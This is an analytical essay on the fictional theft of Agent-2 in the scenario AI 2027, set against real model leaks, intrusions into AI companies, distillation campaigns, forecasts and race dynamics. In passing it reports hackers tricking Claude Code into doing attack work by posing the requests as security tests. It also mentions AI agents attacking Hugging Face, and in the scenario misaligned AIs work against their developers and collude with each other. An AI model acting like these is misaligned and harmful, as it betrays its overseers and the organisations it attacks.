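Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can watch chips and data centres but easily miss a new method. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing than they expected. Better spying might prevent such surprises, but Arnold thinks spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its secrets. If OpenBrain caught a Chinese spy, it couldn't be sure whether Beijing wanted to track its progress or copy its work, and it would close the leak either way. Guarding against theft would then leave China less able to judge how close America is to superintelligence, and more likely to attack out of fear.

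Sabotage after a theft is also limited because DeepCent can keep spare copies of Agent-2 on disks in a safe. American hackers would have to damage the computers that run it or corrupt later versions without anyone noticing. Destroying enough of DeepCent's chips would slow it for much longer than deleting files, but would probably require the missile strikes that the White House in *AI 2027* keeps as a last resort.

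### How America has treated earlier thefts by states

America's public responses to real espionage have been slower and milder than its response in *AI 2027*. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, discovered that hackers had taken information on 21.5 million people from its background-check files. A foreign intelligence service could use such files to find officials with debts or relatives abroad. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but the Obama administration never formally blamed Beijing or announced sanctions for the breach. It ordered federal agencies to spend 30 days fixing their worst security weaknesses.

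Clapper also said that America wouldn't have hesitated to do the same thing given the chance. Governments find it awkward to punish a kind of spying they practise themselves. In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, the players acting as American officials considered taking a Chinese model.

In September 2015, after reports that the United States was preparing sanctions over stolen business secrets, President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. In 2016 the security firm FireEye reported a steep fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, but the fall had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement may have helped for a while, though other causes, including a reorganisation of China's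 military hackers, could explain much of the decline.

The understanding didn't cover the theft of government secrets for intelligence purposes. A stolen AI model would be hard to classify, because it is both a company's most valuable trade secret and a possible weapon. Beijing could claim that it took Agent-2 to defend itself, even as DeepCent used the model to build products.

The response to the SolarWinds hack was tougher. In April 2021, four months after the discovery, America expelled ten members of Russia's diplomatic mission, imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies and restricted American banks' purchases of new Russian government debt. These measures also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 election, so America would probably have done less about the hack alone. They didn't stop the hackers, and in January 2024 Microsoft found that the same group had broken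 into the email accounts of some of Microsoft's senior executives.

These cases don't rule out secret retaliation. They also involved information that couldn't speed up the thief's research the way a stolen model could. A better precedent for attacking DeepCent may be the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, which was intended to stop Iran from building a bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly compare MAIM to American efforts to hold Iran back. If American officials saw DeepCent as a weapons programme, they might accept risks they wouldn't take to punish a theft. But China, unlike Iran, already has nuclear weapons, so attacking its data centres would be far more dangerous.

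### Accusations and talks in 2026

The US government has already responded to Chinese companies allegedly copying American models through distillation. In April 2026, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns against leading American systems. According to TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'*, these entities allegedly used proxy networks to hide their activity and tricks to get round the models' restrictions. The memo came a month before President Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing.

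Some American politicians proposed sanctions. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued their own warning (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). China threatened countermeasures if America tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Yet on 25 September, after another meeting between Trump and Xi, America announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

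The sequence shows that the two governments can accuse each other over AI and negotiate about it in the same month. It doesn't show that the accusations led to the talks, or that the talks will restrain anyone. But it makes the diplomacy in *AI 2027* look somewhat too bleak, since Chinese diplomats in the story make no progress even when their country has an obvious interest in a deal.

Distillation is also a much less serious offence than stealing weights. Kratsios blamed entities based in China and the agencies blamed Chinese companies, which isn't the same as accusing the Chinese state of ordering the campaigns. An American company can close the copiers' accounts, though Martindale notes that it is harder to stop them from buying other people's conversations with the model. A theft like the one in *AI 2027* would involve spies, a break-in and a model that its developer had decided not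 to sell. The US government would have good reason to respond more harshly, and it could do so after a single incident instead of waiting for a pattern.

However, some of the reasons for Washington's caution about distillation would also apply to a theft. China could retaliate against sanctions, and a president might not want to endanger a summit or a trade deal. If the theft of Agent-2 came to light a week before such a meeting, the White House might leave the thief unnamed and focus on tightening security, much as the Obama administration did after the OPM breach.

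## Has a frontier model ever been stolen, and what do forecasters expect?

By the end of October 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the unreleased weights of a leading AI model. Some weights have leaked, but none came from the best model of the day. Hackers and insiders have also taken messages, code and chip designs from leading AI companies. Anyone estimating the chance of a theft like the one in *AI 2027* has to decide how much these cases count.

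### Three sets of weights that got out

The case closest to the scenarios happened to NovelAI, a small company that sells an AI writing and image service. It launched a generator of anime-style pictures on 3 October 2022. Three days later, hackers broke into its code repositories, and somebody soon posted the model and its source code on a file-sharing network. NovelAI quickly confirmed the breach. The generator was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone had been able to download since August, so the thieves gained only NovelAI's improvements.

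LLaMA was much nearer the frontier. Meta announced this family of language models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. By 3 March, somebody had posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta had reported that the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, was competitive with the best models Google had described. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, and released it 11 days after the leak. Whoever leaked LLaMA probably didn't need to break in, because Meta had already given copies to many outsiders. Meta tried to get the files taken down, but in July it published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

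In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. People noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had made by further training Llama 2. Some users found Miqu almost as good as GPT-4, which was ten months old by then.

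### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company didn't involve weights. Linwei Ding, the engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner cited in 2024, joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the later version of his indictment alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account over a year starting in May 2022.

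The files described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer for training and running large models. Files like these could have helped DeepCent run the stolen Agent-2 on its mixed chips, a problem that having the weights doesn't solve. Ding had similar plans for his own Chinese start-up, Zhisuan. One of its documents, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The document was a sales pitch, so it may understate how hard that would be.

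Google discovered the copying in December 2023, about 19 months after Ding's first upload, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he would appear to be at work. Ding had access to the files and copied them gradually, so Google had no obvious break-in to detect. He also took far less data than a full set of weights.

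In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the case as theft for China's benefit. But Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't proved Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Timing may have made this harder to prove, because the judge considered what Ding knew between May 2022 and April 2023, and Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme only later in 2023.

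The trade secret convictions stood. On 1 September, the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. The judge also ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution.

Ding is appealing. In October, almost three years after Google found the uploads, the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions covered five entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding's case is good evidence that an insider can take valuable AI secrets and try to use them in China. It hasn't been proven to be a theft by the Chinese state, though some news reports still describe it as one.

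### Break-ins that stopped short of the weights

In April 2026, outsiders gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models of its time. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, an apparently automated trader commented on the case under a question about weight theft, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights*. It wrote that the access came through the contractor Mercor and that Anthropic said nobody had stolen the weights. The comment is a second-hand summary. The distinction between unauthorised access and theft is important because a company can shut out an unauthorised user but can't take back stolen weights.

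In October 2026, Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting agency DOGE, got into Anthropic's internal messages. It was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers failed to break in for several days. Its AI agents then got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. They reached salary information, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, but no source code or weights. Some of the Slack channels contained discussions of Anthropic's advanced models, according to Inc. Russia.

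Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. If so, its failure to reach the weights is weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects them, because the testers may not have tried hard to get them.

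But the messages might have been enough for a thief looking for algorithmic secrets. Dean estimated that a month's most important secrets would fit in a kilobyte, and employees could easily discuss that much in Slack. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes an unnamed Trump administration official who said that if a new company could do this, "the Chinese aren't far behind". Three federal agencies have contracts with Cathedral, so the company and some officials have an interest in taking its findings seriously. But Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, examined the findings and called them serious.

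OpenAI had a similar intrusion in July. A Reuters investigation, published in The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, describes how three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the store that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI says this store doesn't contain weights or critical details of its models, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere.

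In October, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. A court has yet to decide the case. If the charges are true, an employee of a leading company was willing to spy on it, and a scenario that considers only Chinese agents would leave out cases like his.

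| Case | What outsiders or insiders obtained | Who did it | How close to the frontier | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Weights and source code | Unidentified hackers | Well behind; built on a published model | Someone posted the files |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights that Meta had shared with researchers | Unidentified leaker | Fairly close, but behind GPT-4 | Someone posted the files |
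| Miqu, January 2024 | Compressed weights of an old Mistral model | A customer's employee | Behind GPT-4 | Someone uploaded the model |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Designs for chips and computing systems | Linwei Ding | Used for leading models, but no weights | Google found the uploads |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model | Unauthorised outsiders | At the frontier | Anthropic disclosed it |
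| OpenAI, July 2026 | Code and internal systems | Hacktron's researchers | Unclear; OpenAI says no weights | The researchers told OpenAI |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Slack messages and business records | Cathedral | Discussions of advanced models, but no weights | Monitoring flagged some activity; Cathedral reported it |

The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum would also count as an incident that didn't involve stolen weights. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would too, unless somebody shows that the agents took OpenAI's weights with them.

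### Distillation is far more common

Chinese companies' alleged copying through distillation is on a different scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. These figures are Anthropic's own, and counting suspicious exchanges is easier than determining what a rival learned from them.

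If the average reply was 4 kilobytes, 16 million replies would total 64 GB, less than 3% of the size of Agent-2's weights. Townsend reported that three American security agencies made similar accusations in September. The following month, the AI newsletter thezvi reported that OpenAI had fixed a flaw in its interface connected with "massive fraudulent distillation".

These campaigns needed neither a spy in the company nor a way past its hardware protection, so they are little evidence of whether China could get hold of a model that nobody outside the company is allowed to use. Counting them as thefts would give the false impression that weight theft is almost routine. The campaigns may even make theft less attractive, because a Chinese company that can learn a good deal from a model's replies has less reason to steal its weights.

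A state can also benefit from an American model without copying it. The Cipher Brief describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. The hackers tricked the tool into doing 80% to 90% of the work by disguising their requests as security tests, which they wouldn't have needed to do with their own copy of the model.

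### What forecasters have predicted

The earliest relevant forecast concerned OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022. Meta offered the full weights to researchers on request, as it later did with LLaMA. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked whether the weights would become public through a leak or hack by the start of 2023. The median forecast among 57 forecasters was 1%, and the weights did not become public that way.

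LLaMA leaked two months after that question closed. Size may partly explain the difference. OPT-175B took up about 350 GB and needed several expensive chips to run, whereas the smallest LLaMA took up about 14 GB and hobbyists could soon run it at home. A forecast for LLaMA based on OPT-175B would have been badly wrong, even though the same company shared both models in much the same way.

Forecasts about the leading companies are less reliable. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system* covers weights stolen or leaked from a frontier developer before 2030. In December 2024, the page showed 65%, labeled "Crowd Median", with six forecasters taking part. The label seems to be a prompt to guess what the crowd will say, so 65% may not be the group's actual forecast. The question would also count a careless leak of a minor model, which would do little for China. Metaculus' *Will the estimated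 training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI* addresses this problem with separate forecasts for models above various amounts of training computation.

Manifold's question about a theft before 2027 is stricter. It resolves yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and says it believes the attackers stole the weights of one of its proprietary models. Traders gave this a 41% chance in May 2026.

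Manifold's 41% is hard to reconcile with Metaculus' 65%. Spread evenly over the five years to 2030, 65% comes to about 19% a year, while 41% in seven months comes to nearly 60% a year, even though a secret theft wouldn't count on Manifold. The Manifold market was also so small that an automated trader, which put the true chance at only 18%, moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6% with a bet of 78 units of play money. If the 41% had been right and nothing but the date had changed by the end of October, the chance for the last two months of the year would have been about 14%.

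Another apparently automated trader estimated 25%. One of its reasons for betting against a theft in 2026 was that the security supplement to *AI 2027* has China succeeding in early 2027. Because the estimate relies partly on the scenario, it isn't an independent check on it.

The remaining questions are narrower. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm* is about OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents had taken any OpenAI weights. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* stood at 50% in December 2025, apparently after only three people had traded. New markets on the site commonly start at 50%, so this probably reflects a lack of interest more than a belief that the odds are even. A Russian theft wouldn't count if it stayed secret or if investigators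 couldn't trace it.

| Site and date of the forecast | Event | Deadline | Forecasters or traders | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2022 | A leak or hack makes OPT-175B's weights public | Start of 2023 | 57 | 1% | Didn't happen |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | Theft or leak of any frontier developer's weights | Start of 2030 | 6 | 65%, if this is the crowd's forecast | Open |
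| Manifold, December 2025 | Public attribution of a frontier weight theft to a Russian actor | Start of 2030 | Apparently 3 | 50% | Open |
| Manifold, May 2026 | One of four companies discloses a theft of its weights in a cyberattack | Start of 2027 | Apparently 36 | 41% | Open in May |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | Confirmation that the Hugging Face attackers took OpenAI weights | Start of 2027 | 14 | 7% | Open in September |

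People in the industry can sound more certain. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were inside the companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He may know a lot about how the companies vet their staff, but this was an opinion about spies, and they may have no access to the weights. In Dean's Berkeley poll, 78% of participants thought theft by a state was likely before 2030.

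### Why the leaks are a poor guide

How often weights have got out before may be a poor guide for forecasting theft, because a spy after Agent-2 has to get the file out of a company that is trying to keep it in. A researcher who has permission to download LLaMA can leak it by uploading the file somewhere else.

The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu wanted others to have them, so the leaks soon became public knowledge. Chinese intelligence would want to keep a stolen model to itself. A list of known cases is therefore fairly complete for public leaks but may miss most thefts by governments. The leakers also didn't need much of a motive, whereas a government would have to think the model was worth the risk of getting caught.

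State espionage is a more relevant comparison, and a much more worrying one. Christopher Wray, the former director of the FBI, has testified that the bureau had about 2,000 active investigations into Chinese espionage. That figure includes investigations where nothing may have been stolen, and it covers everything from farming to fighter jets. It makes an attempted theft from a leading AI company very plausible, but it doesn't show how likely the attempt would be to succeed.

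### Nineteen laboratory-years without a confirmed state theft

A narrower count includes only the companies a state would most want to steal from. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have each been targets for about four years, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That makes 16 laboratory-years, where one laboratory-year is one company guarding its models for one year. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released its first model a year later and adds three more. No theft of weights by a state has been confirmed in those 19 laboratory-years.

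Suppose a state had the same chance of stealing model weights from each company in each year. If that chance were 14.6%, all 19 laboratory-years would pass without a theft only 5% of the time (0.854^19 ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, 14.6% is therefore the highest chance that fits the public record. With five companies, it would mean a 55% chance that a state steals from at least one of them in any given year.

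This assumes that every theft becomes public. If half of them stay hidden, each company's annual chance of being robbed could be twice as high, about 29%, with the same public record. The chance that a state robs at least one of the five in a year would then be 82%. If nine in ten stayed hidden, there would be a 14% chance of hearing about none of the 19 thefts even if a state robbed every company every year, so the record would rule out almost nothing.

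A thief also had much less to gain in 2023 than a thief would have once models speed up AI research. If we count only the time since the start of 2025, about nine laboratory-years remain.

| Period counted | If every theft becomes public: one company | If every theft becomes public: any of five | If half stay hidden: one company | If half stay hidden: any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since November 2022 (19 laboratory-years) | 15% | 55% | 29% | 82% |
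| Since January 2025 (9 laboratory-years) | 28% | 81% | 57% | 98% |

These are upper limits on the annual chance of a theft. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to get a best guess instead, starts by treating every possible annual chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 19 clean laboratory-years, it gives a 20% chance that a state steals weights from at least one of the five companies in the next year, and 43% over three years. That starting point is rather pessimistic, because it implies, before any evidence, a 50% chance that a given company loses its weights in a year. Jeffreys' rule, another standard method, starts with more weight on very high and very low chances. It gives 11% and 25%, and the two methods differ this much because there is so little data.

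The calculation also treats the companies' risks as independent, although one weakness could expose several companies at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely heavily on Slack, and Cathedral got in through business software that many other companies use. If companies share a weakness, five of them avoiding theft for a year would be weaker evidence than five independent successes. Security is also changing. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, which could make thefts less likely even as the models become more valuable.

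### Khanna asks the companies about attempts

On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked about every attempt they knew of by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights illegally, and what they were doing to prevent it. Alper, who revealed the letters in the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, wrote that few cases of stolen weights were known and that the companies hadn't immediately responded to her requests for comment.

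Knowing how many attempts have failed would help explain why no thefts have been confirmed. If the five companies had stopped 60 serious attempts by states and lost no weights, the chance of any one attempt succeeding would probably be below 5%. If they had stopped only two, that chance could be as high as 78%. They might then have avoided theft mainly because states had hardly tried. But the companies can count only the attempts they noticed, so even complete answers to Khanna could leave out the most skilful attackers.

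## How much of the race would remain without the theft?

China might never get a model like Agent-2 if OpenBrain stopped the theft or Beijing decided that the risk of war was too high. In *AI 2027*, the theft reduces China's lag, brings military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain, and makes slowing down look like handing the lead to a rival two months behind. Other events in the story contribute to these effects, so some of them would remain without the theft.

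### China's research speed without Agent-2

Dean expects that in December 2026, before the theft, AI will make OpenBrain's algorithmic research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, and DeepCent's 1.5 times as fast. He expects these AI R&D progress multipliers to rise to 5 and 4 in April 2027, and to 25 and 10 in August.

If DeepCent had stayed six months behind OpenBrain, its multiplier in April 2027 would equal OpenBrain's in October 2026. Dean puts OpenBrain's multiplier at 1.3 in December 2025 and 2 in December 2026, so steady percentage growth implies about 1.9 in October. In August 2027, DeepCent's multiplier would equal OpenBrain's in February. OpenBrain's multiplier is 2 in December and 5 in April, so steady percentage growth implies about 3.2 in February. The story has a similar figure, since Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's research in January.

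The table repeats this calculation for other delays. It is only an illustration, because the multipliers themselves are forecasts.

| Project | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent with the theft | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| DeepCent four months behind | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| DeepCent six months behind | 1.9 | 3.2 | 11 |
| DeepCent a year behind | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2 |

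With the theft, DeepCent does about 26 months' worth of unaided research between April and August. It would do about nine if it stayed six months behind. OpenBrain does about 50 over the same period, so DeepCent loses ground even after stealing Agent-2, but it would lose much more without the theft.

The calculation leaves out several factors. Each multiplier compares a project with its own pace without AI, and DeepCent's unaided pace is slower because it has fewer chips. OpenBrain might move faster if it didn't close connections and remove staff after a theft. American sabotage would also slow DeepCent.

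A fixed six-month delay may also understate how far DeepCent would lag. Its multiplier in December 2026 is 1.5, which OpenBrain reached around April, so by this measure it is already eight months behind. If DeepCent's multiplier kept growing at its 2026 rate, it would be only about 1.8 in August 2027, close to the figure for a year's delay.

### What a stolen model adds

If DeepCent stayed six months behind OpenBrain, it would finish its own equivalent of Agent-2 around August 2027. The theft gives it the model in February. By August, DeepCent is two months behind instead of six, so it has kept four of the six months it gained.

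It loses the other two partly because it has fewer chips. In June 2027, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its computing power and uses 25% for experiments. DeepCent has half as much computing power, so running as many copies of an equally demanding model would take up 12%. It could spare that much, though less easily if Beijing also wanted the model for its military and factories.

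DeepCent couldn't run as many experiments as OpenBrain, and a shortage of experiments limits progress more than a shortage of AI researchers does. In March, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Yet OpenBrain's algorithmic research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because the work other than coding doesn't speed up as much.

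The stolen model also becomes outdated quickly. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent takes about a month after the theft to get it running well, and by then OpenBrain is developing Agent-3.

The advantage DeepCent still has from the theft by August comes from what it does with Agent-2 after stealing it. Agent-2 only tripled OpenBrain's research speed when it was new, so to reach a multiplier of 10, DeepCent has to make the model more than three times as useful in six months, with fewer chips than OpenBrain and some help from its spy's reports on Agent-3. If it failed to improve Agent-2 at all, its multiplier in August would be about 3, the same as if it had stolen nothing and stayed six months behind.

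OpenBrain fills three huge data centres with copies of Agent-2 that produce training data, and DeepCent could use its stolen copy the same way, with no limit on how many questions it asks. Better training data would produce a better model, which would speed up the research behind the next one. Even without this compounding, four months of research at 3 times the unaided speed, instead of 1.5 times, would give DeepCent the equivalent of six extra months of unaided research.

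A thief needs a lot of computing power to benefit in this way. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander now thinks most people could use an openly published model but not improve on it, because they lack the computing power. He and others had once feared that anyone with such a model could become a leading developer. DeepCent could improve a stolen model, but more slowly than OpenBrain.

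### Staying close without stealing weights

In the same 2026 post, Alexander writes that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, that this gap has held for several years, and that China makes the best open models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about four months in 2026. By these estimates, real Chinese developers are about as far behind as DeepCent is before it steals anything, or somewhat less. Nobody has confirmed that a state has stolen frontier weights, so Chinese companies have apparently stayed this close without doing so.

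However, these estimates compare models that people can use. A company's best internal model may be months ahead of anything it sells, as Agent-2 is in the story, so China could be further behind the real frontier than its open models suggest. But Chinese companies may also have better unpublished models.

Computing power alone suggests a longer delay. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimates that America has ten times as much of it as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. If that is right, Chinese companies are making up at least six months in other ways. He thinks most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen. Anthropic credits Chinese companies' talent, their skill at finding loopholes in export controls, and large-scale distillation. Anthropic sells the models that it says these companies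 copy, so it has an interest in emphasising distillation, but its explanation doesn't rely on stolen weights.

Distillation would help DeepCent less in early 2027, because OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 or Agent-3, and DeepCent can buy access only to older models until Agent-3-mini comes out in July. Theft is therefore most valuable when the leading company stops selling its best models, since a rival can't train on their answers.

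OpenBrain's secrets would still get out. Dean expects far fewer people to be leaking its research insights by April 2027, because the company restricts access to them. It does so partly because AI now does more of the research and partly in response to the theft. Without the theft, OpenBrain might have waited longer to restrict access, and China might have kept more of its sources. DeepCent could also hire researchers who remember how OpenBrain trained its models.

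China could gain more from American chips than from an American model. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If America also allowed sales of advanced chips, it would add only about twice as much.

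Alexander's rule equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. By that rule, America's lead would shrink by roughly 8 to 17 months if its advantage fell from tenfold to twofold. In *AI 2027*, the theft contributes to a loss of four months. The comparison is rough, because the projections cover chips added in one year rather than each country's total stock, and it assumes that each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead. Still, a government that wants to keep its lead would have as much reason to worry about chip sales as about theft.

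If China were four months behind without a theft, its multiplier in August 2027 would be 5 instead of 10. The Chinese project would be much slower than the one in the story, but American officials would probably still call it a rival. A theft would then shorten China's lag by only two months, compared with four if China had been six months behind.

### Would Washington have stepped in anyway?

The US government is already getting involved when China steals Agent-2. In late 2026 the Defense Department expands its contracts with OpenBrain, and the President adds security requirements before he learns of the theft. The theft then brings government staff into the company and leads directly to retaliation against China.

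Later interventions respond to fears that would exist even if China had stolen nothing. By August, officials can see that AI systems are doing most of the AI research, and they begin to worry about nuclear deterrence, propaganda and AI systems that escape control. In October, after the leaked memo, the White House sets up the committee that oversees OpenBrain because it fears misaligned AI, job losses and a private company with too much power.

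A failed theft might also lead the government to intervene. If OpenBrain had blocked the transfer and traced it to Beijing, the White House would have had much the same reason to tighten security and perhaps to retaliate, but China wouldn't have had Agent-2. A different kind of incident might have the same effect. Writing about open weights, Alexander says governments resist preparing for threats but react strongly, even excessively, once something has gone wrong. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the Hugging Face break-in.

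The answer depends on why the theft didn't happen. If OpenBrain's security was good enough to prevent it, government staff might already have been working there. If Beijing simply decided to wait, OpenBrain would still be vulnerable in March, when it develops the far more valuable Agent-3. In the scenario, alarm over the theft of Agent-2 leads the company to close most of its outside connections, so without that alarm China might have stolen a better model a month or two later.

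### How long could America afford to pause?

The theft affects the decision to slow down most clearly by shortening the time America can pause before it loses its lead. After the theft, DeepCent is two months behind, so it would catch up in two months if OpenBrain stopped improving its models and DeepCent continued along the same path. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, it would need six. Four more months would be a long time for a safety team that has just found signs that Agent-4 is working against the company.

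Without the theft, the slowdown ending might also have been different. In that ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with the safer but weaker Safer-1, which speeds up research 20-fold, and loses its lead by December 2027. If DeepCent were six months behind, its own speedup in December would be about 11-fold. OpenBrain would still be moving faster, and the President would have had less reason to take other companies' chips to restore the lead. If DeepCent were four months behind, its speedup would be 25-fold, and it would be gaining on OpenBrain. The theft would then have mattered much less to this ending, because DeepCent might have caught up later without it.

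American leaders might not have used the extra time. In *AI 2027*, the White House believes in August that it has to keep developing AI or lose catastrophically to China. Without the theft, America would lead by about six months. Some defence officials fear that a lead of that size could leave the other side defenceless, and American leaders could see it either as room for caution or as a chance to win outright. In the race ending, America presses on with a two-month lead and refuses a treaty once the lead has grown to three months.

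Without the theft, American officials also might not know how far ahead they were. They would have to estimate China's progress from spies, chips and published models, whereas after the theft, intelligence agencies at least know which model DeepCent started from. Supporters of racing would then have every reason to quote the smallest estimate of the American lead.

China faces the same uncertainty. In an online discussion of whether to protect weights from theft, one participant argued that racing gets worse when a country fears its rival has a decisive model but can't steal it to check. The participant guessed that it would be safest if major powers could use each other's models. But by stealing a model, China learns only how good OpenBrain was on the day of the theft, and OpenBrain has a better model within weeks. Regular inspections would be more useful, and wouldn't give either side a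 copy of the other's model.

### Critics and games without a theft

One early reader of *AI 2027* thought China barely needed help. The reader believed China had gone from five years behind America to about three months behind in two years, and would take the lead by 2026 if the trend continued. The reader therefore gave at least even odds that Chinese companies would be ahead. The gap has not closed as the reader predicted. Alexander's account of a stable six-month gap fits the *AI 2027* team's assumption better, though it doesn't show that the gap would stay stable once AI did most of the research.

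Another reader argued that a Chinese government that believed the scenario should blockade Taiwan immediately, because nothing else would equalise access to chips within a few years. The reader doubted that China could do so without causing a wider war. In *AI 2027*, Party members discuss a blockade months before the theft, and DeepCent is still short of chips afterwards. If China couldn't steal Agent-2, the hawks would have a stronger case for a blockade, so preventing the theft could make one part of the race more dangerous.

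One of the scenario's writers, explaining why China steals only one model, was more concerned about sabotage. The story assumes that the two sides' attacks roughly cancel out, but the writer was quite unsure about this. If attackers had a bigger advantage, both projects could slow down a good deal, which would change the story substantially whether or not China had stolen Agent-2.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questions whether a long American lead would be safe. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that in the AI 2027 scenario the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves. He argues that people could use slightly weaker AI systems to find software flaws, detect new viruses and resist manipulation. He thinks such defence becomes unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead, so he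 considers a race to beat China risky even if America wins.

Buterin doesn't discuss the theft, but his argument implies that keeping China close in the race could have some benefit. Without the theft, OpenBrain's multiplier in December 2027 would be about 90 times DeepCent's, rather than five times. That would give OpenBrain's misaligned AI a bigger advantage over anyone trying to stop it. But a second AI is a useful check only if its developer can trust it, and DeepCent's AI is also misaligned in both endings, and it makes a deal with its American counterpart.

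A race can also end badly without a theft. The AI systems won the "Optimal China" exercise, and the player's account mentions no stolen model. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable causes the disaster without a foreign thief. These examples don't establish how a real race would go, but both end badly because people lose control of AI, which can happen whether or not China has a copy of the model.

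### The same delay in a slower race

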